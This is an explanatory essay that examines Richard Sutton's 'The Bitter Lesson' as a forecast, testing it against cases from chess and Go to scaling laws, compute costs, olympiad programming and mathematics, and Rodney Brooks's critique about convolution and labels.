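# Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) as a forecast about AI

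## What the essay says and what it predicts

*The Bitter Lesson*, by Richard Sutton (2019), is a short essay about seventy years of research in artificial intelligence (AI). It argues that methods that can use ever more computation have ended up far outperforming methods built on human expertise. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped found reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error. He won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of the Nobel Prize.

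The essay makes a claim about the history of AI, but many readers treat it as a claim about what will work next. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the investor Sonya Huang told Sutton that "bitter lesson pilled" may be the phrase she hears most in her meetings.

### Search and learning

Search means generating many possibilities, such as chess moves or candidate proofs, and keeping the ones that score best. Learning means adjusting a system's internal numbers from data or experience instead of writing its behaviour by hand. Most learning today happens in neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are set by adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time, over many examples, to reduce the network's errors.

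A reinforcement learning program learns by trying actions and favoring those that lead to rewards, rather than from examples of the right answer. Rewards often come late, as in chess, where a player learns the result only at the end. The program can therefore also learn a value function, which is a running estimate of how things will turn out. In *Richard Sutton*, Sutton explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that capturing a chess piece raises the estimate of winning, and that this rise immediately reinforces the move that caused it.

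Search and learning are general methods, meaning that they aren't limited to one domain and keep improving as computation grows. Sutton told Patel that AI researchers once called them "weak methods" because they didn't use expert knowledge, and called systems that did "strong". The strong systems relied on built-in knowledge, which is what researchers know about a domain and design into a system as rules, features or structure.

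### The argument

Sutton starts from the claim that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. This generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The effect grows with time. If the price halves every two years (a round figure, for illustration), a fixed budget buys less than three times as much computation at the end of a three-year project, 32 times as much after ten years and about a thousand times as much after twenty. In Sutton's view, most researchers have worked as if the computation available to them were constant, so they add expertise to their systems because, on that assumption, there is almost nothing else to add.

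He then sets out four historical observations:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. Doing so always helps at first, and it gratifies the researcher.
3. Later the gains level off, and the knowledge may even get in the way of further progress.
4. The breakthrough comes in the end from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

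The third of these needs an explanation because, as Sutton concedes, expertise and computation can in principle be combined. He gives practical reasons why they tend to conflict. Researchers who spend time on one approach have less for the other, people grow attached to the approach they have invested in, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a system until general methods no longer work well with it.

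Sutton draws two conclusions from this history. The first is that researchers should prefer methods that keep improving as they get more computation, and he names only search and learning as seeming to do so without limit. The second is that researchers should stop trying to write down the contents of minds in simple form. He thinks this is hopeless because our ideas of space, objects, other agents and symmetry reflect an endlessly complex outside world, so researchers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture that complexity. The second conclusion is much more radical. A reader could accept that general methods usually win and still think that some facts about the world, such as symmetries, are simple enough to be worth writing down.

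### Chess

Games show how expertise can stand in for computation. If each position offers *b* legal moves and a game lasts *d* moves, a complete search has to cover about *b*^*d* sequences. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) puts *b* at about 35 and *d* at about 80 for chess, and *b* at about 250 and *d* at about 150 for Go. That comes to roughly 10^123 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go, so no program can search them all. It has to stop after some number of moves and estimate who is winning, and skip moves that look poor. Each judgement can come from a human expert or from learning.

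Sutton's first case is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He attributes the win to massive, deep search, and recalls the dismay of researchers who had tried to give computers a human understanding of chess. Deep Blue did search on a massive scale, examining about 200 million positions per second with 30 processors that each had 16 special-purpose chess chips.

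Deep Blue had to score every one of those positions, however, and its scoring formula relied heavily on human chess knowledge. The chips recognised roughly 8,000 patterns on the board, each with its own value, and the engineers created and tuned the large majority by hand. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen describes one that concerns rooks. A rook normally loses value when a pawn of its own side stands in front of it, but Deep Blue gave it about half the value of an open line if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn. The rule was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Grandmasters also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and Deep Blue used a database of 700,000 grandmaster games to favour established opening moves. After Kasparov won the first match in 1996, the team worked on the scoring formula and left the parallel search code largely alone. In *IBM's Deep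 Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), the chip's designer, Hsu, calls speed important but secondary.

Nielsen concludes that Deep Blue was a hybrid of built-in knowledge and search, and he is plainly right about the machine. Whether this weakens Sutton's argument depends on the comparison. Deep Blue did win against programs that tried to understand more and search less. But the match doesn't support the idea that built-in knowledge gets in the way, because Deep Blue's knowledge and search worked together, and the result doesn't show how it would have played without its 8,000 patterns.

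The episode gives more support to the cost claim. Each 1997 chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. Two years later, Hsu estimated that a redesigned chip made with a finer manufacturing process could search about 30 million, which might be enough for a desktop computer to beat the world champion.

### Go

Go took about twenty years longer than chess. It is Sutton's strongest example because the same laboratory built programs with and without human examples and played them against each other.

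Silver and colleagues built DeepMind's AlphaGo by first training a neural network on 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server, until it could predict the player's next move 57% of the time. They then improved it by reinforcement learning, having it play against earlier versions of itself, and trained a second network on self-play games to estimate the winner. During a match, a search procedure used the first network to choose which moves to explore and the second to help judge the positions it reached. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. Human examples were still useful at this stage, because the version of the first network trained only on human moves guided the search better than the stronger version improved by self-play. The team guessed that this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

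AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games altogether. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe it, a single network with random weights looks at the board and produces a set of move probabilities *p* and an estimate *v* of who will win. A search guided by the network then examines 1,600 continuations and arrives at better move probabilities, π. The program plays the game out in this way against itself and records the winner, *z*. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

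(*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong guess about the winner, the second penalises disagreement with the search, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network makes the next round of search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate without anyone having to supply them.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips, while the older program used 48. Not all of that margin came from discarding human data, though, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the architecture each added about 600 points on the Elo scale. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

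AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it had the same learning algorithm and architecture, but it started from human games and used hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. The team also trained an identical network only to imitate human experts. That network was stronger at the start and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one overtook it at playing Go within 24 hours. These results fit Sutton's four observations, since human knowledge helped at first but limited how strong the programs became.

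Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that was still built into the program: the exact rules, a scoring system, a network shaped to the board's grid, and the fact that a Go position means the same after rotation or reflection. The rules matter most because they let the program simulate the consequences of any move perfectly and with very little computation, which few problems outside games allow.

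### Speech

The third case is a speech recognition contest that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. According to Sutton, newer statistical systems that did far more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. The statistical systems used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a path through a series of unseen states, with probabilities for each step and for the sounds each state produces.

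The programme's records do not support this. In 1971 it set a goal of building, within five years, a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Raj Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* compares the systems that Carnegie Mellon University built during the programme. Hearsay-I, from 1972, used separate modules of knowledge about sound, grammar and the task, and got 69% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks. Dragon, the Markov system, followed in 1974. It put all its knowledge into one network and searched every path through it, which cut the sentence error to 51% but ran 5 to 10 times slower.

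Harpy was the first system to meet the target, in 1976. It misunderstood 5% of utterances and ran about ten times faster than the specification required. Bruce Lowerre's doctoral thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), describes it as a deliberate cross between the two predecessors. Harpy kept Dragon's single network but dropped its transition probabilities, which were central to Dragon's statistical model. The network held a hand-specified grammar, a pronunciation graph for every word and rules for how sounds change where words meet. For the 1,011-word task, it had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. Learning played a small part, fitting sound templates and pronunciations to training data. Harpy looked for the best path using beam search, which follows the leading candidates in parallel and drops the rest, so it examined far fewer paths than Dragon did.

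So the winner combined built-in knowledge with a general search method, and used less computation than the statistical entrant. Reddy drew a lesson almost opposite to Sutton's, calling the project one of the few in AI where adding knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate.

Sutton's account of what came afterwards is more accurate. Hidden Markov models drove much of the progress in speech recognition during the 1980s, and neural networks, which used even less built-in knowledge, later replaced them. Even Harpy shows how the gains from built-in knowledge can level off. Its network needed a great deal of memory, and Reddy acknowledged that the design would not extend easily to vocabularies above 10,000 words or to more complex grammar, though he did not think the limit insurmountable. The essay compresses two decades into one competition, which was actually won by the side that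 relied on human knowledge.

### Vision

The essay's fourth case, computer vision, gets four sentences. Early methods looked for edges, simple solid shapes, or SIFT features. SIFT is a hand-designed method that finds distinctive patches in an image and describes each so that it can still be recognized after changes in size and rotation. For years researchers computed features of this kind and trained a fairly simple classifier on them. In 2012 a deep neural network that learned its own features from labelled photographs won the annual ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field switched to such networks within a few years.

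Sutton acknowledges that these networks keep "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution means applying the same small filter at every place in the image, on the assumption that an edge or an eye looks the same wherever it appears. People chose that assumption because they knew something about pictures. Nielsen points out that the best image networks have long relied on such image-specific ideas, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a similar objection within days of the essay's publication. The 2012 result is strong evidence that learned features beat hand-made ones, but weaker evidence for building in only search and learning, because the winning design also built in convolution.

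### The essay as a forecast

Three separate predictions are folded into the argument, and they can fail separately.

The cost claim is that the price of a unit of computation will keep falling exponentially. A lasting halt in that fall would count against it. Larger training budgets would not support it, because spending more on computation does not make it cheaper. Nielsen, who also separates price from spending, expected the trend to slow gradually but guessed that computation might still become a million or more times cheaper over a few decades.

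The overtaking claim is that general methods eventually beat methods that rely on built-in knowledge. A domain would count against it if the knowledge-based approach still led after researchers had had abundant computation and had tried general methods seriously for a long time. Nielsen offers integer factorisation, the problem of splitting a number into primes, where human mathematical insight had brought far more progress than faster hardware. He anticipates the reply that factorisation is not an AI problem, and objects that this defends the claim only by defining AI as the problems where explicit human understanding has done badly.

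The obstruction claim is that built-in knowledge helps at first, then plateaus and holds back further progress. This is stronger than the overtaking claim, because hand-made knowledge could stop mattering as computation grows without doing any harm. Evidence against obstruction would be hybrids that keep improving with scale, or systems that perform worse at scale without the built-in knowledge. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on a possible example, in which some particle physics calculations were close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but worked once researchers built in the relevant symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the lesson holds mainly where knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. Sutton lists symmetries among the things to leave out. Of his four cases, only Go tests obstruction at all directly, and it supports the claim.

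Sutton gives no date or probability for any of his claims. He writes "ultimately", "eventually" and "in the long run". The one period he specifies, slightly longer than a typical research project, is how long it takes for more computation to become available, not how long methods that rely on it take to win. Nielsen asks whether "ultimately" means 5 years, 20 or 100. He guesses, without claiming evidence, that a self-taught program like AlphaGo Zero would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. If so, a researcher who followed the lesson too early would also have lost. The lack of dates also makes the forecast hard to refute, because any lead that a knowledge-based system holds can be dismissed as temporary. Sutton's four examples are successes picked after the fact, so they don't show how often computation-heavy projects succeed. Estimating that would require counting the failures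 too.

The essay gives little support to the popular reading that scale alone is enough. Sutton says progress in speech recognition came when computation was plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use", and somebody had to invent that means. AlphaGo Zero is a similar case, since much of its advantage over the earlier program came from a better network and a better training loop.

### Sutton's later glosses

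In May 2026 Sutton posted a 26-word version of the lesson. Giving the gist of it from memory to Sequoia Capital, he said not to be distracted by human knowledge, as AI often has been, and to concentrate on methods such as search and learning that scale with computation. He added that the lesson does not rule out sophisticated techniques: "You need fancy algorithms, but you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation." When one interviewer suggested that the contrast was with scaling on data, Sutton corrected him, saying it was with scaling on human input.

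He also softened, or at least shifted, the obstruction claim. He told Sequoia Capital that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that in principle it and learning should work together, but that in practice they have conflicted because people who loved existing knowledge wanted it to win. This attributes the obstruction to researchers more than to machines. With Patel in 2025 he had already gone further, accepting a reading on which hand-tuning does work but scales much worse than computation. That reading keeps the overtaking claim but largely drops the obstruction claim.

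Patel also asked whether the lesson would still apply once AI systems could do AI research, since millions of artificial researchers might then produce hand-crafted solutions as fast as computation grew. Sutton was unconcerned. He called the lesson an empirical observation about one period of seventy years, and said "it doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years". Earlier in the conversation, however, he had used it to predict that systems that learn from experience would supersede large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of human text.

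## The case that large language models proved it right

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in a text. Many people who build LLMs think the models' success confirms Sutton's lesson, and at least one had reached much the same conclusion before Sutton published it.

### The Big Blob of Compute

In 2017 Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic, wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it to Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, and called Sutton's idea "basically the same". The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter very little, and that progress depends on seven things. Amodei listed the first five as:

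1. the amount of raw computation
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which also has to cover a broad range
4. the length of training
5. an objective that keeps working as everything else grows

The sixth and seventh concerned normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside a large network stable during training.

Two of Amodei's seven factors are about data, which Sutton's essay doesn't name as a driver of progress. This omission matters more for an LLM, which starts from what people have written, than for a program like AlphaGo Zero, which made its own data by playing itself. Amodei is also more dismissive of technique than Sutton, who welcomes sophisticated algorithms if they scale.

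Amodei learned the importance of broad data from OpenAI's first two GPT models. By his account, GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of mostly literary text and did poorly on other kinds, while GPT-2 was trained on a wide scrape of web pages and began to generalise. It could continue a list of house sizes and prices, in effect doing a crude linear regression, although it had never seen that exact task. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as its training broadens. That training began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. His main remaining doubt is about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

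An early 2026 essay on the economics site Econlib also concludes that Sutton was right about the direction of AI. Older language software relied on linguistic rules and symbolic structure, whereas GPT-3 and its successors use a generic network and have improved more reliably with scale than with clever architecture. The essay adds that scale alone is not enough, and that people still have to shape and steer the models.

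### Scaling laws

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, Amodei among them, put numbers on the idea. They published scaling laws, which are measured formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its data and its training computation. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the laws held over many orders of magnitude, so researchers could use cheap small models to predict how an expensive large one would perform. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

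*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* · *C*^(−α)

Here *L* is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. *C* can stand for computation, data or model size. *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large *C* gets, *A* is a constant, and α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as *C* grows.

Suppose the floor is 1.9, a model's loss is 2.9 and α is 0.1. These values are realistic. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used the same floor and measured an exponent of 0.093 for computation. Ten times the computation multiplies the removable error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, which brings the loss down to 2.69. A hundred times brings the loss to 2.53, and a thousand times halves the removable error, bringing the loss to 2.40. The typical probability that the model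 gives the correct next token rises from about 5.5% at the start to about 9% at that point. Each step takes ten times more computation than the last and lowers the loss by less, but the reduction is predictable. The formula doesn't show which abilities will appear at a given loss, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local empirical model whose slope may differ elsewhere.

A developer also has to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model a quarter of the size can be trained on four times as much text with the same computation. Kaplan and colleagues had advised increasing model size much faster than data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, on four times as much data as the 280-billion-weight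 Gopher. Chinchilla performed better than Gopher with the same amount of computation.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so a hundred times the computation calls for about ten times the weights and ten times the text. This fits Amodei's list better than a reading of Sutton in which only computation counts. It also means that the supply of human text could limit scaling.

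OpenAI scaled up pre-training, the first and broadest training phase, about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. The paper attributes the new capabilities to doing more or less the same thing at ever larger scales, but it says pre-training grew little after GPT-4, as developers turned to reinforcement learning. Amodei said in 2026 that pre-training was still bringing gains.

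### Scaling reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for LLMs, the reward typically depends on a whole attempt at a problem. The reward is verifiable if a program can compute it, for instance by checking a final answer or running code against tests.

Patel put it to Amodei that this kind of training had no publicly known scaling law. In fact one had appeared four months earlier. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on experiments and fitted an S-shaped curve:

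*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R* is the share of problems solved, *R*₀ is its starting value and *A* is its ceiling. *C*mid is the computation needed to reach half the total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted performance over the next 50,000.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe. Computing the network's final layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and Amodei's last two factors cover this kind of numerical detail. Khatri and colleagues cite the bitter lesson by name for another result, that some methods that lead with little compute fall behind with a lot of it. This resembles Sutton's claim that general methods overtake those with built-in human knowledge, but all the methods they compared were general, so the result doesn't test that claim.

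Later results are mixed. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports laws for two game environments that predicted results at up to a hundred times the computation used to fit them. Results for LLMs are less regular on tasks that differ from the training task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. This suggests we shouldn't assume that skill at one task will spread to others, but it doesn't refute Amodei, who expects generalisation from training on many kinds of task.

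The amount of computation that reinforcement learning needs could also become a problem. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark data to compare more reinforcement learning with letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Matching the gain from 100 times more computation at the answering stage typically took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, the research group Epoch AI replied that the data are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since those models. Reinforcement learning can also let a model solve tasks that it could not have solved with any amount of extra computation at the answering stage.

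### Is computation still getting cheaper?

In *A Better Lesson* (2019), Brooks disputed the claim that the cost of computation would keep falling. He wrote that Moore's law was slowing, and that some computer architects thought the doubling time for computation on a single chip was moving from one year to twenty. He added that faster machines had drawn more power since about 2006, when shrinking transistors stopped reducing energy use proportionally. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

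The slowdown Brooks described has not shown up in AI chips. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* compares Nvidia's P100, launched in 2016, with the GB300, which went on sale in 2025. After inflation, the newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much but has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. That is an increase of about 49% a year over nine years, the same rate Epoch AI estimates for all AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, with a range of 36% to 66%. The figures use peak performance from specification sheets, and real workloads may gain much less. Brooks's point about power has held up better, since the largest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes.

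Cheaper chips, however, explain only a small part of the growth in training computation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training computation for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and training costs 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, computation grows about 625-fold in four years, with higher spending contributing a factor of 150 and cheaper computation a factor of about 4. If developers had kept their budgets flat, a 49% annual gain in computation per dollar would have given them about 11 times as much computation after six years, compared with the actual increase of about 10,000-fold.

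Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Sutton's argument depends on computation getting cheaper and doesn't predict such large investment. The Econlib essay makes the related point that people can see that a method scales only once someone pays to scale it up.

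Prices even rose for part of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip by then well behind the newest generation, had risen 40%. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* estimates that a leading laboratory's computation triples each year, and attributes a factor of 1.4 to better chips, 1.2 to new factories and 1.8 to AI taking manufacturing capacity from other devices. The last source will start to run out by the end of 2027. Late in November, though, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Sutton's claim about falling costs holds on the evidence up to 2025, and a year of high rents doesn't refute a claim about decades. But growth in training computation depends far more on budgets than on falling costs, and budgets can't keep growing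 3.5-fold every year.

### Programming

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested the overtaking claim unusually directly. It compared a system that used strategies designed by people with a later model that had to find its own. Both attempted the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

The first system, o1-ioi, started from OpenAI's o1 model and received extra reinforcement learning on programming. Engineers then designed a procedure for using it in the contest:

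1. Split each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately.
2. Generate 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
3. Run the candidates on test inputs written by the model, and group those that give identical outputs.
4. Rank the groups using a learned score and penalties tuned on earlier olympiads.
5. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The second model, o3, was trained with much more reinforcement learning and used no such procedure. OpenAI sampled 1,024 answers to each whole problem and submitted the 50 that took the most computation. The table also gives ratings from simulated contests on CodeForces, a competitive programming site.

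| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 points, 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, without the designed strategy | 1807 | 156 (random selection) |
| o1-ioi, with the designed strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3, without it | 2724 | 395.64 |

With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi scored 362.14 points, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. It could therefore already produce good solutions but struggled to pick them out. The o3 model had learned on its own to do some of this checking. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was simple but slow, and compared its output with that of its faster solution.

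This is good evidence that general methods overtake hand-engineered ones, but not that the engineers' strategy held anything back. The strategy added 57 points to o1-ioi's score, and OpenAI didn't report testing o3 with it. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, since o3 was a newer model with more training.

Designed strategies have also remained useful for other models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used clustering and ranking much like OpenAI's to bring gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) still combined specialised training with a designed loop for correcting answers. Both systems use human design to direct a large search, so they also benefit from more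 computation.

### Mathematics

The same shift from specialised to general systems took a year in olympiad mathematics. Google DeepMind attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems with two specialised programs. AlphaProof had learned through reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a hand-built engine for geometric deduction. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the programs took up to three days on some of them. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

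In 2025 an experimental general reasoning model from OpenAI and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of six olympiad problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. Gemini was still somewhat specialised, because Google had given it a selection of good solutions and general hints on such problems. AlphaProof, the earlier specialised system, was also a learning system, so the result is clearer evidence for general models over specialised ones than for learning over hand-written knowledge.

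By the autumn of 2026 AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On October 6 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, under the usual assumptions, even slightly beating the standard approximations is intractable in general for many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction. Later that month OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

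On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose LLM. The method relied partly on an expert's sense of direction, at least early on, because Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

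The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than a referee could read. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein later confirmed both it and a version of 76,000 lines. Lean's role is something like that of the rules of Go in AlphaGo Zero. People wrote its logic, which can reliably check whether a step is valid but can't show which step to try. These proofs strongly support the overtaking claim in mathematics, where programs built on hand-written reasoning rules had never settled problems of this standing, but few other fields have such an exact way to check results.

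### How much came from better algorithms

Algorithms have improved along with hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 review by Grace, which found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware to progress in chess, Go and several other computing problems. For LLMs, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. That is about a threefold gain each year, much faster than chip prices have fallen. If this gain came from a steady supply of human ideas, Amodei's claim that cleverness matters very little would be hard to defend.

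Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations from small models to measure their effect. Together, these innovations accounted for only a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested still left the total below 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Before 2017 many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Transformers replaced them, and let each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The projected advantage grows to 352 times at the amounts of computation used for training in 2023. Moving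 from Kaplan's advice on data to Chinchilla's multiplies the gain by another 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360 times, but the switch to transformers and the change in data advice account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

The projection extends far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than Gopher. The result is also sensitive to how well LSTMs would have scaled with more careful tuning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the bias towards large scales as conclusively shown, a stronger claim than experiments of this size can support.

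Better data may account for much of the rest. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares advances in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a later open model, with advances in training text over the same period. Training text grew from about 9 billion tokens of web pages upvoted by Reddit users to far larger collections, filtered by programs that learn which pages improve a model. The advances in data helped more, though the essay calls it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that data quality and a few scale-dependent changes explain most of the measured gain, but warns that different assumptions can shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

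If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the evidence supports Sutton's version of the lesson better than Amodei's. The transformer, a human invention, mattered enormously, but mainly because it made better use of growing computation. They estimate that with small amounts of computation, a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give. A researcher testing a new idea with little computation could therefore miss its value, and if computation stopped growing, much of the progress in algorithms might slow too.

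## The case that human knowledge moved instead of losing

Six days after Sutton published his essay, Brooks replied that machine learning had moved human knowledge into the design of the network, the labels on the training data and the chips, rather than removing it from AI. He twice called it "sleight of hand" to ignore the human work this involved.

### Convolution

Brooks's leading example was convolution. He thought it "pedantic to the extreme" to make a network learn for itself that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and he expected this to increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude.

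Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google tried it the following year in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They cut each picture into square patches and fed them to a standard transformer as if they were words. The transformer applies the same weights to every patch, but it starts with no information about which patches are neighbours and has to learn the layout of a picture from data. The team trained the transformer and ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, on labelled photographs, then adapted both to other image tasks.

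With 1.3 million training images, the ResNets did better. With 303 million, the transformers overtook them and needed only a quarter to half as much computation for the same performance. Hybrids, which put convolutional layers in front of a transformer, did slightly better when computation was limited, but this advantage vanished in larger models. So Brooks was wrong about the computation required, at least where data are plentiful. The ResNets also levelled off sooner as the data grew, as the obstruction claim predicts.

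That last result depended on which convolutional network was used. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) objected that such comparisons often used the original ResNet design. They trained a newer convolutional network, NFNet, on about 4 billion labelled images for up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's chips, and it reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet. They estimated that a transformer that had scored 90.2% would have needed about 120,000 core-hours on the same hardware. The match is approximate because they used published transformer results instead of new runs, and because NFNet suits those chips.

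Smith and colleagues concluded that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because computation and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. Their result also counts against the idea that built-in human knowledge obstructs progress, since convolution still helped, or at least did no harm, at a scale where it should have been a burden. A hybrid of the two designs had already done slightly better than either, scoring 90.88% in *CoAtNet* (2021). Convolution is still in use. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports that a convolutional network consistently beat a comparable transformer on chest X-rays when researchers retrained all the weights.

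A defender of Sutton has a simpler answer to Brooks: the essay explicitly allows convolution and certain invariances. But the essay also says researchers should not build in symmetries, and the idea that an object stays the same when it moves across a picture is a symmetry. Sutton doesn't explain how to tell the invariances he allows from the symmetries he rules out.

### Labels, design and cost

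Brooks's argument about labels starts with a network for self-driving cars that classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. He wrote that no person would do this, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Human vision has colour constancy, meaning it corrects for lighting when judging a colour, and the network lacked this. Brooks expected the reply that larger training sets would fix the problem, but he thought that putting the knowledge into labels was building it in just as much as writing a colour constancy stage by hand.

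The two are not quite equivalent, because a label gives the right answer for one picture but no method for reaching it. The network still has to learn a method that works on unlabelled pictures. Labels have also become less necessary. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained a transformer without labels by having it guess hidden patches of images, and it ended up 4% behind one pre-trained on labels. *DINOv3* (2025) described a family of models derived from a 7-billion-weight network that learned without labels. These models matched rivals at classifying pictures and clearly beat them on tasks that need a judgement about every part of the image.

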